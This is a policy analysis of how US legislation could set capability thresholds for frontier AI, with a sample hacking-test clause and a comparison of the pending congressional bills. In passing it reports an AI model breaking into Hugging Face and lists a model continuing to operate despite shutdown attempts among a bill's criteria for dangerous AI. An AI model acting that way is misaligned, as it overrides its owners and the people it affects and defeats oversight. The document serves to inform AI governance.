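American legislators can define a threshold in the statute, let an agency define it by regulation, or combine the two. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* explains that a statute has more democratic legitimacy and is harder to challenge, while an agency can draw on more expertise and update its definition more easily.

Old export controls show what can go wrong with a number that is hard to update. In the 1990s, the United States defined a supercomputer by how many operations it could perform per second. Ordinary computers soon reached that speed, so the government had to raise the figure repeatedly. The measure itself eventually became obsolete, which left the controls largely ineffective for several years.

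Agencies aren't necessarily fast either. They usually have to publish a proposed rule, collect comments and respond to them, which can take from several months to several years. White House review of an important rule can add months. An agency can skip some steps for good cause, as the Commerce Department did in October 2023 when it waived the usual 30-day wait for a rule on advanced chips. Congress could also set deadlines or shorten the process. Without such provisions, a new hacking test might be out of date before it took effect.

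Khan adds that public comment and a duty to give reasons also protect against capture by industry. OpenAI's blueprint calls for adaptive institutions but doesn't describe a process for revising binding rules. A reasonable compromise would be to require full consultation for changes to the pass mark but let the agency replace an obsolete test network quickly.

Since a 2024 Supreme Court decision, *Loper Bright*, courts no longer have to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. *Legal Considerations* illustrates the change with a 2011 case about "small electric motors". Manufacturers argued that motors above one horsepower weren't small, but the court deferred to the Energy Department, which had included motors of up to three horsepower. Today a court would probably decide for itself which reading was better. If Congress restricted models with "advanced cyber capabilities"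 and didn't clearly authorise an agency to define the phrase, a judge might have to decide whether a model that succeeded in 40% of attempts was advanced enough.

Congress can avoid much of this problem by delegating the power explicitly. The Constitution requires Congress to give the agency an "intelligible principle" to follow, which is easy to do. The Supreme Court kept this standard in June 2025, when it upheld a federal programme that subsidises phone and internet service. But under the major questions doctrine, courts also expect clear authorisation for decisions of great economic or political significance. An agency with a general power to define frontier models by "technical conditions" might lose in court if it replaced a compute threshold with a capability threshold and then restricted releases. A careful statute would therefore state that the agency may set capability thresholds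 and restrict models that reach them.

The EU has a comparable limit. Its legislature must settle the essential elements of a law itself and can delegate only the rest to the Commission.

Secret tests also raise the issue of fair notice. In 1995 a federal appeals court cancelled a $25,000 fine against General Electric because the Environmental Protection Agency's rules had not given the company fair warning of how the agency interpreted them. A developer fined for exceeding a classified threshold could make the same argument.

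A legislature can keep the test secret and still give developers most of the notice they need by publishing the ability being tested, the method and the pass mark. Driving examiners similarly publish what a candidate must be able to do but not the route. The law could also start a developer's duties only when the regulator notifies the developer of the result, so that no one is punished for failing to predict a score.

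A developer also needs enough information to contest a finding. After the president ordered Ralls, a Chinese-owned company, to give up wind farms near a US Navy site, an appeals court held in 2014 that the company was entitled to see and answer the unclassified evidence against it. A regulator could give a developer the records of its own model's attempts without revealing the other networks the regulator uses. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that auditors let companies correct factual errors without influencing the conclusions. The June executive order, however, creates no right that a developer could enforce against the government.

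### A sample clause for cyberattacks

The following clause is an illustration and doesn't come from any bill. Its numbers are invented.

1. **Scope.** This section covers any general-purpose AI model whose developer used more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train it.
2. **Submission.** The developer must submit the model to the Agency before releasing it, and again before releasing a substantially modified version. The Agency must notify the developer of its finding within 30 days, and may extend this period once by 30 days. The developer may not release the model during this period.
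3. **Test.** The Agency must give the model 100 attempts to take control of each of five networks. Each network must resemble that of a medium-sized company, with automated defences but no human defenders. The Agency must switch off the model's safeguards, give it no human help and supply the most effective tools available. It may spend up to $1,000 on computing per attempt.
4. **Threshold.** The model crosses the threshold if it succeeds in at least 40 attempts on each of two or more networks.
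5. **Duties.** If the model crosses the threshold, the developer must protect its weights to the Agency's published security standard and give access only to customers whose identity and purpose it has checked. If the Agency misses its deadline, these duties apply until it makes a finding.
6. **Revision.** The Agency must publish its method but may keep the networks secret. It may change the networks, tools, spending limit and pass mark by rule, as long as the test still measures the ability to take control of a medium-sized company's network.
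7. **Appeal.** The developer may demand one retest on new networks and may challenge a finding in court. The duties remain in force until the Agency or the court reverses the finding.
8. **Penalties.** A developer that breaks this section owes up to 5% of its worldwide yearly turnover, and a court may order it to withdraw the model.

The clause is meant to catch models that can take over such a network at least half the time. The pass mark is 40 rather than 50 to allow for bad luck. A model with a true success rate of 50% would reach 40 successes on a given network in about 98% of tests, while a model with a true rate of 30% would do so in about 2%.

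Requiring two networks prevents one odd result from deciding the outcome. If a model had a 30% success rate on all five networks and the results were independent, it would have about a 10% chance of reaching 40 successes on at least one network, but less than a 1% chance of doing so on at least two. Computing for a full test would cost at most $500,000.

The clause disadvantages a developer with excellent safeguards, because it restricts the model even if the public could never use the dangerous ability. The second test, with safeguards on, would address this by letting the Agency permit a general release if skilled testers failed to bypass the safeguards within a set time.

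### A model released with open weights

Suppose a developer wants to publish a model's weights so that anyone can download and modify them. If the model scores 60 on two networks, the clause prevents publication, because the developer can't check every user once the weights are public.

If the model scores 30 on every network, the developer may publish its weights. Suppose that a few months later, other people train it further on examples of successful attacks, and it starts to succeed 60% of the time. They should have submitted the modified version before sharing it, but the Agency may never find them. Restricting the original developer at this point would achieve nothing, since it can't recall the copies. Khan notes that the developer can't observe incidents involving a model once its weights are public, so it may not know what has happened.

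The Agency could allow for this by training the model on hacking tasks before testing it, and by using a lower pass mark for open-weight models. With a pass mark of 20, a model with a true success rate of 30% would reach the mark on a given network in about 99% of tests. The law could also require the developer to offer the model through its own servers for six months before releasing the weights, so that problems emerge while the developer can still withdraw the model.

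These changes would restrict some models that nobody would have misused, which would hurt researchers and small companies that rely on open weights. Schuett and colleagues found that experts disagreed about separate thresholds for open models, with average agreement of −0.42 in the private sector and 0.52 elsewhere. The clause also could not cover open models published abroad.

### A distilled model below the compute line

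Distilling a student model from a much larger one might take only about a quarter of the training compute set as the threshold in the sample clause. Under that clause, the Agency tests only models that reach the threshold, so the student's developer would have no obligations even if the student could take over all five networks in 90 of 100 attempts.

Anthropic's framework has the same gap. It covers only developers that use more than 10²⁵ FLOP and have large revenues or research budgets, although it suggests a capability threshold may make sense later.

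Lowering the compute threshold to 10²⁴ would cover this student model but also many harmless models, and a more efficient student could still fall below it. Reported compute is also hard to check. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) found that none of the regimes it reviewed had an independent technical way to verify the figures or to tell whether a developer had used distillation to avoid a threshold.

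ControlAI would apply its bans on dangerous capabilities even to models below the compute threshold. The sample clause could do the same by letting the Agency call in any general-purpose model it reasonably suspects could pass the test. The clause could also automatically cover any model trained mainly on the output of a model that has crossed the threshold. A small developer that doesn't know its model is dangerous should face penalties only if it ignores the Agency's notice.

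The call-in power depends on the Agency learning about the model in time. Anthropic wants channels for developers to report distillation attacks, in which outsiders train a copy of a model on its answers, and these reports could alert the Agency. But the call-in power comes too late if the copy's weights are already public when the Agency finds out.

### A model used only inside the company

A company could train a model, use it for a year to write software and run experiments, and never release it. The clause would not apply, because its duties begin when the developer prepares for a release. The duty to vet customers would also have little effect, because the model would have no customers.

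An unreleased model can still harm outsiders, as the Hugging Face break-in showed. The AI Kill Switch Act, a House bill written after that incident, would probably not have covered it, because the bill applies to systems offered to third parties and excludes incidents during structured testing (Broadband Breakfast, *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill*, 2026). Anthropic's framework would require developers to report to the government on internal models that are substantially riskier than their public ones, but it wouldn't restrict those models.

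The clause could instead require a developer to submit a model before releasing it or within 30 days of first using it for anything except safety testing, whichever came first. If the model crossed the threshold, the developer would have to limit access to named staff, record what they did with the model and keep it off outside networks unless the Agency agreed. The Agency could run its tests on the company's premises to avoid creating another copy of the weights that could be stolen.

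Those duties would still start too late to prevent a break-in during the developer's own tests, so the law would also need a rule on secure test environments.

Developers also produce many internal versions of a model, and the Agency couldn't run 500 attempts on each. It could let developers screen them with a shorter test and submit only those that succeeded in, say, two of ten attempts. A developer could then avoid the official test by screening badly, so the Agency would need to inspect the developer's records and repeat some of the screening tests without warning.

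## The bills before the US Congress

Five proposals in the US Congress would let federal officials block, suspend or restrict an advanced AI model, but none appears to state how capable a model must be before they act. The SAFE AI Act comes closest to a binding capability threshold because it would require models to meet government safety standards. Officials could write those standards as levels of capability, though the draft doesn't seem to require it.

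All five bills are at an early stage. On 23 July 2026, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, and Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act. *Congress moves at tech pace* describes the FRONTIER Act as the frontier-oversight core of the Great American AI Act, a 269-page draft from June. Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced the American AI Security Act on 10 November. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act dates from 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. The SAFE AI Act, from Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, is still a discussion draft.

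### How the five proposals compare

| | SAFE AI Act | MONITOR Act | FRONTIER Act | American AI Security Act | AI Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Frontier models | Advanced models | Above 10²⁶ operations, in the June draft | Foundation models covered by Commerce Department rules | Over $100 million to train, and $500 million in revenue the year before |
| Who tests | Government evaluators inside companies | Independent verification organizations | Developers and independent verification organizations | The NSA | Nobody |
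| Who can block a model | The Commerce Secretary | The government, by refusing approval | The Commerce Secretary, in an emergency | The NSA, through its recommendations | The Homeland Security Department, after an incident |
| Capability threshold | An agency could set one | Unclear | Developers write their own | Names kinds of capability, apparently without levels | None |
| Internal use | Covered | Unclear | Covered | Probably not covered | Not covered |
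| When duties begin | Emergency orders almost at once, most duties after 18 months | Unclear | First audit within a year, in the June draft | After the Commerce Department writes rules | After rules due within 90 days |
| State law | Stronger laws survive | Stronger laws survive | As introduced, bars new state duties; as revised, stronger laws survive | Unclear | Unclear |

The proposals disagree most about who should examine a model. The SAFE draft would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test each model before internal use or release, as Hashim and colleagues explain. The MONITOR and FRONTIER Acts would rely on independent verification organizations. Gottheimer, whose bill would give the job to the NSA, said in November that outside testers can help developers but lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews, according to MeriTalk. He has a good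 point about cyber and weapons tests, which may depend on classified knowledge of real attackers.

But government testers may come under political pressure. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported in November that staff at the Commerce Department's AI centre, which it calls CAISSI (apparently CAISI under a new name), were informally reporting to a White House office, which raised concerns about the centre's independence. If its evaluators helped decide which models could go on sale, a president could use them to favour one company over another.

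Under the June draft of the FRONTIER Act, a licensed organization would assess every six months whether a large developer was doing enough to reduce catastrophic risk, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. That would give auditors more to judge than they will have in Illinois, where they mainly check whether the developer followed its own framework. The developer writes the thresholds in both cases.

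Bullock (2026) points out in *Congress Should Do Something* that the June draft would penalise a company for not hiring an auditor or for withholding records, but might not make it act on a bad report. He still considers the draft the best federal framework proposed so far, partly because it would let the Commerce Department set a "minimum quality" for safety frameworks. He notes that California has no realistic way to make xAI expand its cursory published framework. The Commerce Department could perhaps use that power to demand more detailed thresholds, but it would probably need clearer authority to choose the thresholds itself.

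The FRONTIER Act would also let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk", according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). This power would depend on a forecast of harm rather than on the model's level of capability.

Anthropic's rival draft has a similar trigger but would give officials less power. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that the draft leaves the decision to a judge and prohibits other agencies from suspending a model. The draft seems designed to prevent a repeat of the June order that shut down Fable 5. thezvi's newsletter post *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling* quotes Bullock, who calls the draft weaker than the FRONTIER Act but sees some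 sense in the limits, since a president who disliked a particular company could easily abuse emergency powers. The post itself argues that Anthropic is protecting its business at the expense of safety.

The MONITOR Act would require approval before the release of any advanced model. A licensing law can work without a capability threshold, because the regulator can judge each application separately. Developers would know that they needed approval, but not necessarily which capabilities would lead to a refusal. Schiff (2026), in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, argued that Congress should require every AI company to have independent monitors inside it. He compared AI today to social media, where he thinks Congress failed by letting companies regulate themselves.

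The AI Kill Switch Act would require companies to maintain the ability to shut down their systems. After a serious incident, the Department of Homeland Security could order a slowdown or shutdown, with penalties of up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order, according to Broadband Breakfast. The bill's revenue test is based on what an operator earned from the system in the previous year. A newly launched system would have no revenue from that year, so on a literal reading the department couldn't shut it down. That would exempt new models when people know least about them, unless the final rules treated successive models as one system.

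### The power to bound capability growth

Under the SAFE draft, CAISI could require companies to specify and obey "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities", or bounds on what they put into developing frontier models. It could also make them "maintain specified levels of meaningful human oversight". Hashim and colleagues conclude that CAISI could in effect ban fully automated AI research. They call the draft the first bill to deal directly with the pace of AI development.

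Unlike a capability threshold, a bound on growth limits how quickly a company's models improve, not how capable they may become. Suppose CAISI allowed an increase of 20 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index. A leading company that gained 19 points every year would never break the rule, even after its models could design new weapons. A company far behind the frontier might gain 30 points in a year and break it with a harmless model. The bound could still be useful alongside thresholds, since it would give regulators and defenders more time to prepare before models reached the next threshold.

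In the figures that Anterola and colleagues used, for example, Claude Mythos Preview scored 16 points more than a model Anthropic had released 134 days earlier. Under a bound of 30 points a year, that gain would have had to take about 195 days, so Anthropic would have needed to wait another two months.

CAISI would have to decide which step the company must delay. A developer learns a model's score only after training at least part of it, so a limit on capability could penalise a company for a result it didn't expect. Making the company wait before using or releasing the model would be fairer. A limit on training compute would be easier to obey, but better algorithms could make capabilities grow faster than the regulator intended.

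The draft also doesn't make clear who would choose the number. It lets CAISI require companies to "specify" bounds, which suggests that each company would propose its own. If CAISI could reject a lax proposal, a public authority would have the final say. Otherwise, a company could comply by specifying a rate faster than it ever expected to achieve, much as a developer in California can choose a high threshold.

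Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has suggested a simpler rule. His outline for legislation, published on 30 November, includes a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a company uses a powerful new model to develop its successor, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. A regulator could enforce this by checking dates and records of use, without measuring any company's rate of progress. But the wait would be just as long after a small improvement as after a large one. Amodei also proposed mandatory safety thresholds that companies must meet before advancing their models further.

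### Eighteen months before most duties begin

If Congress passed the SAFE draft in March 2027, most of its requirements would presumably take effect in September 2028. Hashim and colleagues consider this delay the draft's biggest problem. Recent cyber tests support their view. Models beat a much harder corporate network eight months after first completing AISI's original one, which is less than half the proposed delay. A test that CAISI designed soon after the law passed might therefore be too easy by the time it became mandatory.

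Some delay is hard to avoid, because the government would have to hire evaluators, write standards and consult the public. Bullock argues for starting early because agencies cannot build this kind of expertise in days or even months. But companies could start reporting incidents within weeks, and AISI has already shown how to test models' hacking skills. Standards for biology and automated AI research would take longer. Congress could give each duty its own starting date instead of delaying most of them until the slowest is ready.

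Until then, the Commerce Secretary could use emergency orders, which Jacobs describes as a targeted power to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). The orders would have a firmer legal basis than the export control letter that the Commerce Department sent Anthropic in June. But without evaluators inside the companies, the department would have to learn about the danger from voluntary tests, whistleblowers or an incident.

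### When the NSA misses its deadline

Under the American AI Security Act, a developer would have to give the NSA access to a covered model before its first release, and again after any substantial modification. The NSA would have 30 days, with a possible 30-day extension, to look for capabilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. The developer would generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations before deploying the model, but could deploy it if the government didn't finish its review in time, MeriTalk reports.

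If a developer submitted a model on 1 March and the NSA used its extension, the developer could therefore release the model at the end of April even if nobody had finished testing it. This rule would protect companies from a government that blocks a model by doing nothing, and from open-ended waits like the one before GPT-5.6's general release. A firm deadline would also give Congress a reason to pay for enough reviewers.

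The NSA might not finish every review before the deadline. Suppose five developers each submit four new or substantially modified models a year, and each review takes a team 60 days. One team can complete six reviews a year, so the NSA would need four teams to review all 20 models. With only two teams, it would review 12, and developers could release the other eight without a completed review. The NSA would presumably start with the models that looked most dangerous, but it can't always identify them before testing. The most capable models may also take the longest to test, so the deadline could pass before the NSA finishes reviewing the models that worry Congress most.

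Congress could reduce this danger by limiting an untested model to vetted customers until the NSA finished.

The bill identifies which kinds of capability the NSA should look for, which most of the other proposals don't do. It doesn't appear to state how much of a capability is too much, so the NSA could recommend strict safeguards for one model and none for a similar one. The agency might use its classified cyber threshold as a guide. Developers would then have to follow recommendations based on a threshold that currently has no legal force, and they might still not know what it was.

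### A ban based on what models can do

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed something closer to a red line in law. Their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, introduced in September 2026, would prohibit the release of superintelligent AI and pause advanced AI development until Congress set up a federal agency to oversee it. Crowell & Moring list several abilities in the bill's definition of superintelligence:

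- accelerating AI research and development
- getting into secured systems without authorisation
- continuing to operate when a human tries to shut the system down

A legislature would set the threshold, based mostly on what a model can do. But these abilities come in degrees, and the summary doesn't specify how much of each would trigger the ban. If any one ability were enough, the ban might already cover existing models, since OpenAI's model broke into Hugging Face and METR found that Anthropic's research had accelerated. If the ban applied only to models with all of them, a developer might avoid it by making a very dangerous model easy to switch off.

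Such uncertainty would be a serious problem in a law that could break up companies and imprison executives for decades. TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'* points out that regulators would have to decide when improvements across many abilities become unacceptable. Sanders plans to revive the bill in January. Casar argues that slowing development is not enough, while Amodei considers a complete halt infeasible and undesirable because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first.

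Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal took the opposite approach in their Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025. It would require government testing of any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, whatever the model could do. According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, the Energy Secretary could propose a new definition, but it would take effect only if Congress approved it by joint resolution. This would keep the decision with elected representatives but make an outdated definition almost as hard to change as any other law. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reports that the senators were pressing congressional leaders for a vote in September.

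### Whether federal law would replace state law

For three years, the June draft would have overridden any state law "specifically regulating" the development of an AI model. Its definition of development, which Bullock quotes, includes deciding before deployment whether a model satisfies "applicable safety or capability thresholds". The draft would therefore probably have overridden any capability threshold a state set for releases, and it contained no federal threshold to replace it.

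Supporters of preemption want one national rule. In MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws*, Representative Erin Houchin warns that fifty different state laws could make the United States fall behind China. ARI's president, Brad Carson, replies in the same article that states have been a backstop while Congress has stalled. In Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three year preemption of state laws* (2026), Brendan Steinhauser of the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI says that a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts". Bullock would have accepted new federal rules that replaced only the state laws on frontier AI, but he thought courts would read the draft more broadly. He concluded that it would do more harm than good as written.

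Several sponsors have since moved towards a federal minimum that states can exceed. The FRONTIER Act as introduced would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. Trahan's revised version, which she outlined on 19 November, would keep state laws with stronger protections and override those with weaker ones. It would also require disclosures and audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement, according to a Politico report cited in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Obernolte had not agreed to the changes. The SAFE draft and the MONITOR Act would also leave stronger state laws in place.

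The June draft, for example, gave developers 15 days to report most critical incidents, while New York's law gives them 72 hours. New York could keep its shorter deadline if Congress made the federal rule a minimum standard, but not if Congress made it the only standard.

Capability thresholds would be harder to vary between states. Suppose federal law restricts models that succeed in 40 of 100 attempts at a hacking test, but California sets its threshold at 20. A developer whose model scores 30 could release it everywhere except California. But the developer would struggle to keep an online service out of one large state, and couldn't keep published weights out at all, so California might in effect set the threshold for the whole country. This is the best argument for a single national threshold, though it is much less persuasive when the federal law doesn't contain one.

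Preemption of state AI laws still has support. A September draft from Senate negotiators combined an override of those laws with a duty of care and a power to block unsafe models, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). Anthropic's draft would also override some state laws.

### Prospects after the November elections

Bills that Congress hasn't passed by 3 January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Obernolte said in late November that House Republicans hoped to pass the summer's AI bill before then, according to Vedomosti's *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026). Lieu wants a vote on the AI Kill Switch Act by that date too. He is about to join the House Democratic leadership, so his bill should have a good chance of being reintroduced if it lapses.

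Democrats will have at least a 259–173 majority in the new House and a 56–44 majority in the Senate, according to Lau and colleagues. Most bills need 60 Senate votes to overcome a filibuster, so even with every Democrat in favour, a bill would need four Republicans. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, thinks an AI bill could probably get those votes, partly because Republicans such as Hawley and Marsha Blackburn already favour action.

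A presidential veto would be much harder to overcome. If every member votes, an override takes 67 senators and 290 representatives, so it would need at least 11 Republican senators and about 31 House Republicans. Wiblin expects sponsors would either fail to find these votes or have to weaken a bill until it was no longer very useful. He suggests attaching AI provisions to must-pass legislation, which a president is more reluctant to veto.

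President Trump opposes licensing, so he would probably veto the MONITOR Act. He might also veto the SAFE draft because it includes a power to block releases. The AI Kill Switch Act may be easier for him to accept, because it lets officials intervene only after an incident. His position isn't entirely predictable, though. His administration restricted models from Anthropic and OpenAI in June, and Bullock notes that senior officials had considered a licensing system like the one for medicines.

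In one exit poll, 56% of voters said AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote, according to Crowell & Moring. That figure combines worries about dangerous models with objections to local data-centre projects, so it is weak evidence that voters support any particular safety rule.

The Democrats also have to agree among themselves. Hakeem Jeffries, the likely Speaker, has not ruled out a special House panel on AI, but some incoming committee leaders have lobbied against one to protect their own authority. The AI Kill Switch Act is before the Homeland Security Committee, while the American AI Security Act went to the Energy and Commerce and Intelligence committees. In the Senate, Maria Cantwell, the top Democrat on the Commerce Committee, has her own framework with a role for federal testing (Roll Call, *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework*,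 2026). Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047 and SB 53, will join the House in January and wants independently verified safety standards and fines for companies that violate them.

Wiblin thinks the measures most likely to win very large majorities may include whistleblower protection, mandatory incident reports and kill switches, and rules to stop China from stealing model weights. Congress could pass all of these and still leave developers to decide how capable a model must be before they restrict it.
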